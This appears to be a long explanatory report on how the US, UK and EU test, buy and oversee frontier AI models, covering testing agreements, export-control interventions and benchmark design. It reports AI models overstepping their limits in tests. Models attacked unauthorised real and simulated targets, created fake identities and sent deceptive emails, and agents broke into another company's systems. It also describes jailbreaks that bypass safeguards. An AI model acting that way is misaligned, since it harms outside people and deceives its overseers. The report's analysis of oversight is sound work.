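# Oversight of partnerships between governments and AI developers: testing, standards, independent review and public accountability

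## What governments and AI developers do together

Governments and the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models work together in four main ways. Officials test the models for dangerous abilities, often before public release. Government departments buy the models. Political leaders negotiate safety pledges with chief executives. Government scientists do research with company engineers and help them write technical standards, which are shared specifications for how to build or measure something. In the United States and the United Kingdom, most of this is voluntary for the companies, so they have considerable influence over how closely anyone examines them.

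A developer is a company that builds and releases AI models. Only a few developers build frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. The ones that deal most with governments are OpenAI (maker of the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude), Google and its research division Google DeepMind (Gemini), xAI (Grok), Meta and Microsoft. Nvidia, which supplies most of the chips these developers use, signs some of the same documents as they do.

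### The public bodies

A 2023 executive order of the Biden administration established the US testing body as the AI Safety Institute (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the Commerce Department. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, noted that the new name dropped the word "safety" and quoted Lutnick's pledge that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". Carvao (2025), in a Harvard Kennedy School commentary, found the announcement somewhat contradictory because the centre would hold companies to national security standards but not limit them by those standards.

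The centre's next change of name resulted from an order by President Donald Trump replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", which the White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 29 September. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reported that federal agencies must use the new term in official communications. By 12 October, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) gave the centre's name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Documents about Washington's AISI, CAISI and CAISSI therefore all concern the same small office.

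The UK also has an AISI, which the government founded as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In February 2025, days after an international AI summit in Paris, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. According to ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established*, the new name was meant to reflect a focus on risks with security implications, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has more than 100 technical staff.

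Both bodies dropped "safety" from their names within four months. The new names are weak evidence about their work. Axios reported that observers expected the US centre to shift from AI safety to speeding up AI development, but the centre continued to test models.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has a statute behind it, unlike the other two. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, and developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. The office can demand information and evaluate models itself, and the Commission can fine developers that break the rules. The British institute has no such powers, and its founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that it "is not a regulator".

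### What each side gives and gets

In May 2026 the US centre announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had made with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and has since renegotiated. Developers let government evaluators examine models before release, and frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that refusals don't hide what a model can do. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The government learns about upcoming models early and sees how American models compare with foreign ones. The developer gets feedback that it may use or ignore, from tests that it could not easily run alone because some draw on secret knowledge about weapons or intelligence, and presumably it can also tell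 customers that its models were tested.

(Testing does not always need a partner. When a developer publishes a model's files for anyone to download, as the Chinese company Z.ai did with GLM-5.2 in June 2026, a government can simply run the model, and the US centre did assess that one.)

Governments also buy AI systems from developers. In May 2026, the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security. The department gets capable software, and the companies get business from a customer that will find it hard to leave once its staff have built their work around a particular model. The government then has its own reason to want the supplier to do well.

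Pledges are easier to make. On 29 September 2026, after a meeting with Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a four-point plan that centres on internal controls and independent audits. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. The administration can show a worried public that it has acted, without the federal legislation that Trump opposes. The companies avoid, for now, federal rules written by others.

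The Genesis Mission, an executive order directing the Department of Energy and various science agencies to adopt AI, is a current case of joint research. Representatives of 24 technology companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, met officials in December 2025 to coordinate on it (Long, 2025, *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives*). NIST joined in August 2026 through its centres for AI in manufacturing and in critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026). The agencies want the companies' models and engineers, while the companies get hard scientific problems to try their models on and a place in the discussions as agencies decide which tools to adopt.

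Standards work involves a similar exchange. Part of the US centre's job is to help industry develop voluntary standards. The developers' engineers contribute detailed knowledge of how the models behave, which a useful standard requires. In return, the developers gain influence over standards that buyers, regulators or courts may later use to judge them.

### One government in several roles

Each of these arrangements is defensible by itself, but one government runs all of them at once, with the same few companies. During 2026 the US federal government tested frontier models, installed some on classified networks, obtained pledges from their developers and promoted American AI abroad. If Congress passes a law on frontier models, the federal government will also regulate them.

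Some government offices that oversee AI are also expected to promote it. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists evaluating models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons among the office's duties. It also lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and ensuring US dominance of international standards. If an evaluator there finds a serious flaw in an American model, foreign regulators could use the finding to argue for rules that the office is supposed to resist. The conflict is milder in the UK, where the government wrote in 2023 that the AI Safety Institute's safety work would "pave the way for increased adoption" of advanced AI. The EU AI Office must both enforce the AI Act and encourage European AI.

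There is a reasonable case for keeping the roles close together. The AI Security Institute says its collaborations with companies give it privileged access to how they develop their models, which lets it support their safety-related decisions. A body that could also fine those companies might hear less from them. But developers can withdraw access that depends on goodwill, which gives testers a motive to stay on good terms with them.

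The motive is stronger because the developer knows so much more than the tester. US road safety officials can crash an ordinary car into a wall and measure what happens to the dummies, but an unreleased frontier model sits on its developer's computers, and the developer decides which version outsiders see, for how long, and with what explanation. In its 2023 paper, the UK government noted that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the top companies and that neither governments nor anyone else outside could verify the results. Government testing has grown a great deal since then, so this overstates the problem in 2026, but developers still know far more about their models than testers do. Much of the expertise is also in the companies, so governments that want people who understand frontier models often hire from them. The British institute's chief technology officer,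 for example, used to lead a team at OpenAI. Such hiring brings in knowledge that a civil service would struggle to develop by itself, but it also means that some testers examine the work of former colleagues, and perhaps of future employers.

Political scientists call it capture when an overseer serves the interests of those it oversees instead of the public's. It can happen without bribery. Suppose a testing body finds a serious weakness a week before a launch, and its managers soften the report because they fear the developer will not share its next model. The managers may sincerely think they are protecting future tests, but the public still gets a worse warning to suit the developer.

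The US centre for AI safety has stopped publishing its research, and its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a report by the Associated Press. Some critics see a risk in these changes that findings could be altered or muted in deference to the technology industry, though the report gives no instance of an altered finding. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

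The usual remedy for capture is accountability, in which one party must explain its conduct to another that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why the centre no longer published its reports on AI systems. Congress can hold the centre accountable in this sense, at least on paper, because it can demand an answer, judge it and change the centre's budget or legal duties. The September pledge provides less accountability. It calls for an independent board-level committee to review progress reports on a company's controls, but that committee sits within the company, and nobody outside has gained the power to punish a breach.

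In a partnership, the developer has to answer to the government, and the government has to answer to the public for how it handled the developer. A testing programme can achieve only the first of these, for example if officials question a company hard but tell nobody what they learned.

### How to tell whether a check works

Announcements of new agreements and institutes say little about whether any of this makes AI safer. Four questions help to separate the stronger evidence from the weaker, and they apply equally to a test, an audit, a pledge or a contract term:

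- Did the check take place?
- Did it find anything?
- Did the finding change a decision?
- Did harm fall as a result?

British tests of OpenAI's models in late 2026 show what such testing can usually establish. Before the public release of GPT-6 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether the model would attack targets that nobody had authorised it to touch when it was told only to complete a cybersecurity exercise. Several AI systems had recently done this to real organisations. Another AI model simulated the whole environment, so no action reached the real world, and the testers switched off the filters that normally block such behaviour. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out unauthorised attack activity at a higher rate than two earlier OpenAI models, and that in some runs it created fake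 identities to deceive software developers. Because the filters were off and the environment was simulated, the results show what the model attempts but do not predict how often the public product would do harm.

A second test came closer to showing a changed decision. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, gives results from a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, again with the safeguards disabled. GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 runs. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. One public agency therefore acted on the finding, but it is harder to establish whether companies then repaired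 their networks, and harder still to establish whether those repairs stopped any intruder.

For nearly every mechanism, outsiders can more easily learn that a check happened than what it found. A check leaves a dated record and both sides usually like to announce it, but the tester or the developer chooses which findings to release. Some of that secrecy is sensible, since a full account of how a model broke into a network would help the next attacker, but some is harder to justify. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI in August 2026 but decided not to release it. Without the framework, outsiders cannot tell what a passing result would mean. The British institute has been more open, though it had been testing for two years before its first public overview, which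 the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) presented.

Decisions are harder to trace because developers make them in private and for several reasons at once. A company might delay a launch because of a government finding, an ordinary software fault or a change in a competitor's launch date. The British institute's founding paper gives it no responsibility for release decisions. The institute says it supports companies' safety decisions, but confirming its influence would require the companies' internal records.

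Reduction in harm is the hardest effect to measure, because it requires estimating what would have happened without the check. The worst outcomes are rare, so a year without one is weak evidence that the check worked. Models, safeguards, attackers and laws also change at the same time, and there is seldom an untested group of similar models for comparison.

A test can reduce harm even if it finds nothing, because a developer that expects it may fix its model beforehand. A clean result may mean that the model was always safe, that the developer fixed it before the test, or that the test was too weak to catch the problem. To tell which, an outsider needs to know how hard the testers tried and what the developer changed before they arrived.

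## Agreements to test models before release

Government testers can examine an unreleased model only if its developer gives them access, usually under a testing agreement. The United States and the United Kingdom both have such agreements with the main developers. In June 2026 Trump also issued an executive order under which developers can offer their most capable models to US security agencies for up to 30 days. All three arrangements are voluntary and formally leave the release decision to the developer. That summer, however, the US government forced one developer to withdraw two models and got another to delay one, in both cases without using a testing agreement.

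### From signature to release

The first American agreements were memoranda of understanding (MOUs), which record what two parties intend to do but usually aren't legally binding. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in August 2024 and gave the US centre access to major new models before and after release. A spokesperson told Axios in May 2026 that both partnerships were continuing under "updated MOUs". NIST said the centre had renegotiated them to match the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, and it presented the May agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as an extension of the same work. NIST has announced these agreements without publishing their texts, so outsiders can't see how much notice a developer must give, whether it may refuse a particular test, or how either side can end the arrangement.

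According to the announcements and the developers' accounts, developers usually give government evaluators access to a model in the weeks before its launch, while their own staff and private contractors are also testing it. The evaluators may need the version that customers will get as well as the one with reduced safeguards, because testing the customer version shows how hard it would be for a member of the public to reach the model's dangerous abilities.

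Developers safeguard a model partly by training it to decline dangerous requests and partly by using classifiers, smaller AI systems that check a conversation and block harmful replies. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past these safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Testers who see only a version without these safeguards may report an alarming ability without knowing whether any customer could use it.

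The agreements announced in May 2026 support testing in unclassified environments and in classified ones, presumably for tests that draw on secret knowledge. The US centre leads the unclassified evaluations and coordinates with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they regularly send feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that the centre convenes.

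Findings then go back to the developer, which can fix the problem, add a safeguard, limit who gets the model, or release it as planned. NIST describes the intended result as "voluntary product improvements". Its announcement mentions no power to block a launch and no requirement that developers explain why they rejected a recommendation.

Where a test runs can also affect people outside it. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and with key cybersecurity classifiers switched off. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute traced the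 actions to a few connected behaviours and began building network controls and real-time monitoring to catch them earlier. A government that asks for a model without its safeguards takes on part of the developer's job of containing it. The institute later tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, which avoided the danger to outsiders.

### The British agreements

The UK institute also needs developers' consent to test their models. The British government has published memoranda of understanding with some developers, including Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. These are broad, non-binding statements about using AI in public services, attracting investment and sharing technical information. They don't include the terms on which the institute receives a particular model, so although Britain has published more text than the United States, it has disclosed little more about access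 to models.

The AI Security Institute intends to keep working this way. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) says the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and cites three years of testing models in partnership with industry and other technical bodies, including the US centre. The institute and the US centre have sometimes tested together. NIST lists a joint pre-deployment test from when both were called safety institutes, and another joint exercise from after both had changed their names.

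British testing covers more than the American order does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report the company issued for that model in September, has separate sections for the institute's evaluations of alignment and of monitorability. Alignment means, roughly, whether a model pursues what its developer and users intend. Monitorability is how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. A model could stay below every threshold for hacking ability and still do badly on both evaluations.

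### Executive Order 14409

Trump cancelled a signing ceremony for the American order on 21 May 2026 because he thought that version might weaken the US lead over China. He signed a revised version on 2 June without any event (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). In public statements that day, the White House stressed that it was not overseeing all new models.

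The full text is published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It centres on the "covered frontier model", a model whose cyber abilities, such as hacking, reach a threshold that officials set through a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting several other officials. The definition does not cover abilities related to biological and chemical weapons, which the US centre also tests for. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through the director of NIST.

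Under the order, a developer can ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to a covered model with protections for the developer's trade secrets, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners". These organisations get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure such as banks and utilities.

The order allows the government access to a model for "up to 30 days" before the developer plans to release it to other trusted partners, who may get it well before the public does. As I read this wording, the government could have access for a month before the first partners do, then watch them use the model before its public release. Press reports usually describe the access period less precisely, as the month before public release. The order sets no minimum, so a developer that offered three days would still comply. O'Brien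 reported that some in the industry had expected a longer period.

The administration bases its claim that the scheme is voluntary on a sentence in the order, under which nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing them. This limits what officials can do under the order, but not their powers under other laws. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, pointed out that the limit does not cover export controls, which restrict which foreigners may receive sensitive technology. It added that a model designated for its cyber abilities would be a strong candidate for such controls. A developer that volunteers a model for review may therefore help to build the case for restricting it.

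The order gives companies no new rights they could enforce in court. If officials mishandled a model a developer lent them, the developer would have to rely on other law or a separate contract. The law firm Ropes & Gray advised companies to study the confidentiality and intellectual property terms before taking part, since the order left those details for later negotiation.

### The framework of August 2026

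Those details went into a framework that the order required within 60 days. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that a White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but did not describe its contents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through the framework with a larger group of companies. The White House has not published the text, so what is publicly known about its terms comes from people who attended or heard about the briefings.

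Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, citing several sources, that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, unlike an open model, which anyone can download. The sources said the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or what counts as a national security risk. Reviewers come from various parts of the administration. During the review, the models are kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of everyone who uses them.

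Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. A developer keeps training and adjusting a model until late in the process, so results from an early version may not apply to the one customers get. But a test in the last month leaves little time to fix deep problems, and by then the company may have booked computing capacity and promised customers a release date. Testing could include both a rough early test and a check of the final version, but nothing reported about the framework provides for the early test.

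Another reported term is that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan took this to mean the developer's own employees. If that's right, the framework covers internal deployment, the use of an unreleased model inside the company that built it, which governance proposals have often neglected. Such use had already proved risky in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, partly by means of an unreleased model. But the phrase could also refer to government staff, and nobody outside the briefings can tell without the text.

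Excluding open models is practical because a government can test a published model without permission. But the exclusion leaves these models uncovered before release, when a developer could still decide not to publish. Once a model is published, nobody can recall every copy. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said the framework was never going to be the right tool for Chinese open models. These models include some of the systems that most worry Washington, and their developers have little reason to seek American approval.

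The order and the framework also leave unclear who can become a trusted partner. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed that NIST publish criteria based on the work an organisation does. The choice of partners has commercial as well as defensive consequences, since a bank or software company with early access to a powerful model gains an advantage over its competitors.

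### What government testing has changed

NIST reported that the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, in an announcement that covered testing both before and after release. It did not say how many of the evaluations took place before release, how many found a serious flaw, or how many led to a change.

The best documented repairs were made in 2025 to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. That September, OpenAI reported that the US centre had found two previously unknown security weaknesses in it. An attacker who combined them with a method of tricking the model could take control of the session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day. The centre had early access to learn how the product worked, but it found the weaknesses in the released version, so its findings did not affect the launch.

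In the same account, OpenAI described more than a dozen reports from the British institute on ways around the company's safeguards against biological misuse. The institute began this work before ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 were released, and some of its reports led OpenAI to fix products or improve classifiers. This comes close to showing that government testers can make a model safer before release, but the evidence is OpenAI's own account, and the company did not report that either launch date changed.

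The largest intervention of 2026, a US government directive to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5, came after the model's safeguards had done well in tests. Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for selected organisations doing defensive security work. In the preceding weeks, the US government, the British institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

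Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

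The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argued that this was a minor bypass. In the company's tests, several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model tried could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but it named the models, so others could repeat the comparison. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* emphasized instead that Fable's safeguards were supposed to block this kind of use.

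The government and Anthropic disagree about what counts as a failure. If a safeguard doesn't stop a behaviour it is meant to stop, officials may reasonably worry about what else it will miss. Anthropic replies that it set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, so someone can get some blocked requests through without reaching anything dangerous. The two sides had no shared scale of severity to settle the question, but Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it.

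Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. According to Anthropic, the US centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's testers rated the old safeguards highly even though a bypass of them had led another part of the government to take the model off the market.

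The release decision changed twice, when Anthropic withdrew the models and when it brought them back with a fix. But another company found the bypass after launch, and the government acted through export controls. The public record doesn't show whether pre-release testers missed the bypass or found similar ones and judged them tolerable.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a better example of the government changing a launch beforehand. In late June, two White House offices asked the company to limit the model at first to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Officials had already previewed its capabilities, and a source said they stepped in because these were "Mythos-like". OpenAI complied and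 launched the model generally on 9 July, after about two weeks of limited access.

OpenAI rated the model, which it called Sol, below its most serious category of cyber risk. Fortune (2026) reported that in tests on the Firefox and Chrome web browsers, Sol found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one. OpenAI planned two more weeks of attacks by human testers before the full launch. The delay allowed time for that work and may have made the product safer, but no published account identifies a flaw that government testers found in those two weeks and OpenAI then fixed. The government changed the release because of how capable the model was, and that does not show that a test exposed a defect.

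Google said on 21 July that it had given the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). No change to that launch became public. The case of GPT-6 Astra is more informative, because OpenAI released the model despite the unauthorised attacks that the British institute had seen in simulation. The finding may, however, have influenced the safeguards around the public version.

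Developers have also failed to provide access at all. Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading developers had not yet let the new British institute test models before release, months after backing such testing at an international summit. This failure came before any embarrassing finding, and no release decision changed as a result. Access improved later that year, and the joint American and British tests are part of the evidence.

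The US centre evaluates Chinese open models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, after the developers have made their release decisions.

### Cooperation, withdrawal and pressure

The main argument for voluntary access is that it gets testers into the companies quickly and on good terms. The May agreements needed no new law. Even the voluntary order took longer than planned because officials disagreed over how restrictive it should be, and a compulsory scheme would probably have taken even longer. Good terms matter because testers need a lot of help from the company's engineers. A law can require a company to hand over a model, but it is harder to compel engineers to explain the model's quirks or suggest where it might fail.

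Anthropic's promises at the end of June 2026 show how far such cooperation can go. The company offered designated officials expanded early access to its models and their safeguards, technical staff to work beside government evaluators, and a significant share of computing power for government testing and research. It also promised to tell officials about significant jailbreaks and to share the resulting safeguards for independent testing. But it published these promises on the day the export controls ended, after a shutdown of more than two weeks. Pressure was not the whole explanation, since the company had already collaborated voluntarily for nearly two years, but the offer is poor evidence that it would have promised as much out of goodwill alone.

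Critics object that a developer can withdraw access just when a finding would damage it. There is no public case of a developer cutting off American or British testers after a bad result. This is only mildly reassuring, because the terms of access are mostly private and a company could reduce its cooperation without ending it. It could deliver the next model a week closer to release than the last one, or withhold the version without safeguards, and blame scheduling in both cases. If an agreement publicly specified a minimum testing period and the model versions to be provided, outsiders could at least see when a company did less. Complete withdrawal is less likely while competitors take part. Ropes & Gray warned that companies that do not participate may face informal pressure and damage to their reputation.

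Some critics have the opposite worry, that participation is voluntary only on paper. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the August scheme a "de facto licensing regime". The summer's events lend this some support. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" GPT-5.6. Another source said Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing it without approval, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos*. That advice was hard to refuse because OpenAI received it within two weeks of seeing the government take its main competitor's best models off the market.

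Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that agreeing was the best path to a wide release as soon as possible, according to The Information. He also wrote in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model". Both statements fit a commercial decision made under pressure, but they don't show that the government would have punished a refusal, and no company is known to have refused. "De facto licensing" is therefore too strong a term for the scheme as a whole, which leaves out open models and probably most less advanced developers, but it fairly describes the situation of the two or three companies at the frontier in June 2026.

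The pressure partly addresses the worry about withdrawal, since a developer that refuses to let officials test a powerful model now has reason to fear export controls. But this depends on who holds office and what they want. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, publicly opposed the restrictions on releases. A White House that agreed with him could drop them without changing any agreement. Officials could also use their discretion against a company they disliked. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raised that possibility when Trump signed the order, and gave Anthropic as the example because it was then in a legal fight with the Pentagon over a contract. The public accounts connect the June directive to Amazon's report, not to that fight. But because there is no published test for when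 officials may intervene, a company in Anthropic's position has no good way to check whether such a dispute influenced their decision.

Anthropic has asked for binding rules. In its June statement, it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Such a law could specify what developers must hand over and when, which would deal with late or partial access, and could give them grounds to challenge a decision. It might also make developers more guarded with testers whose findings could stop a launch. For now, some companies that missed the August briefing may not opt in because they don't know enough about what they would be agreeing to, Semafor reported.

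## Benchmarks that neither side controls

Testers who have access to a model still need an agreed way to judge how dangerous a result is. When Anthropic and the Commerce Department disagreed in June 2026 about the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, they had no shared scale for judging how serious it was. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, can provide one, but whoever controls the benchmark can bias the results. A developer may want a low score on a test of dangerous abilities and a high score on a test that customers read about. A government may want its own country's models to look good, or want grounds for restricting one of them. The usual protection is to divide the work among people with different interests and make them commit to their choices before they see any scores.

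Other industries divide the work differently. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) studied audits in nine high-risk industries and split each audit into developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three stages, while for radio devices private auditors collect and judge the evidence. Public bodies tended to do more where the possible harm was greater and the information more sensitive, though the study did not measure whether those audits worked better.

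### How to make and run one

The choice of tasks can decide a benchmark's result before anyone runs a model. A developer helping to write a hacking benchmark could steer it towards puzzles that its model is bad at, and an official could favour tasks that foreign models fail. To prevent this, the organisers can write down the ability they want to measure, collect tasks from several contributors with no stake in the result, and freeze the list. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors define their own measures instead of checking the ones a company has picked.

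The organisers then need a custodian who keeps the answers from developers and records who has seen them. It also helps to keep a holdout set, which is a portion of the tasks that no developer sees in advance. Keeping these tasks secret is hard with closed models because every question passes through the developer's servers. The developer's staff could in principle recover the questions, solve them and train the next model on the answers. Testers can retire questions after use, run a copy of the model on government machines, or insist that the developer keep no logs. Open models avoid this problem because testers can run them themselves.

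Scoring is simplest where a computer can check the answer. Where a person or another AI model has to judge how harmful a reply is, the grader should follow a written guide and not know which company's model wrote the reply, since knowing may make the grader lenient or harsh. The threshold also has to be set before the model is tested. Otherwise, if a model scores 48%, its developer will argue for a threshold of 50%, and an official who wants to restrict it will argue for 45%. Brundage and his co-authors would let companies correct factual errors in an audit without influencing its conclusions, and the same rule suits a benchmark.

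Testers also choose how much effort to put into elicitation, which means using tools, prompts and repeated attempts to bring out a model's full ability. They often cap this effort at a set number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A developer that wants its model to look safe could use weak prompts and a small token budget, and a tester could make one model look more capable than its rivals by working longer on it. A fair comparison needs the same tools and budget for each model, but a test of what a determined attacker could achieve needs as much effort as the testers can manage, so the two aims can require different test runs.

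Whoever writes up the results can still mislead by reporting only the best run, dropping failures or leaving out the uncertainty. The remedy is to publish every planned result with its margin of error, and to say in advance when a run may be thrown out.

### Fifty tasks, ten attempts

Suppose a benchmark has 50 tasks and a threshold of 50%, and a model solves 30 of them, scoring 60%. The 50 tasks are only a sample of those the testers could have written, so a different 50 would probably have given a different score. The standard error, which measures how much scores vary between samples, is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about twice that far on either side of the score, from roughly 46% to 74%. Since the interval includes 50%, the testers cannot say that the model passed the threshold.

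They also cannot say that the model fell short of the threshold. If passing the threshold means that a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards, someone has to decide beforehand whether an inconclusive result also triggers them. Given the same 30 correct answers, this model would be restricted under a rule that requires proof of safety but not under one that requires proof of danger.

With 400 tasks and the same 60% score, the standard error falls to about 2.4 points and the interval runs from 55% to 65%, so the whole interval is clearly above the threshold. Eight times as many tasks make the interval only about 2.8 times narrower, because precision grows with the square root of the number of tasks. The extra tasks also have to differ from each other, since eight versions of each of the original 50 puzzles would add much less information than the formula implies.

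Running more tasks costs more money, and the AI Security Institute has released a tool that keeps running a test where the uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough. This is reasonable if the testers fix the stopping rule beforehand, because stopping whenever the score suits them would bias it.

The number of attempts can matter even more than the number of tasks. If a model solves a task in 10% of single attempts, it has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, and over 99% in 50. A developer could therefore report 10% and a worried official 65% for the same model and task, and both would be accurate. The multi-attempt figure is more useful when an attacker needs only one success and can retry unnoticed for a week, while the single-attempt figure is more useful when the first failure raises an alarm, as it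 might for a burglar.

Published results mix average success rates with counts of challenges solved at least once. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an account of hacking tests on that model, reports an average success rate of 59% on one set of scenarios, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On another set, GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 challenges "at least once". Readers need to know how many attempts the model had before they can compare the second result, which sounds much stronger, with the first.

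(An average can also hide a great deal. A model that always solves one task in ten and never solves the others has a 10% success rate too, and ten attempts would not raise it at all. Testers need to report results for each task to show the difference.)

### Who held the FrontierMath answers

The best-known dispute over who controls a benchmark concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI announced in November 2024. The following month, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had scored 25.2%, when the previous best was 2.0%. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, but Epoch did not disclose this until around the time o3 was announced.

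Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the questions and solutions, apart from a holdout set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. OpenAI would get only the questions for that set. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else, so another group could not easily repeat its tests.

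The contract also barred Epoch from publicly disclosing OpenAI's role without the company's permission. Epoch could still tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, but many of them did not know. The LessWrong forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* complained that most people had expected the questions and answers to stay fully private and only Epoch to run the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that more than 60 mathematicians had worked on the benchmark and that Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch had admitted mistakes.

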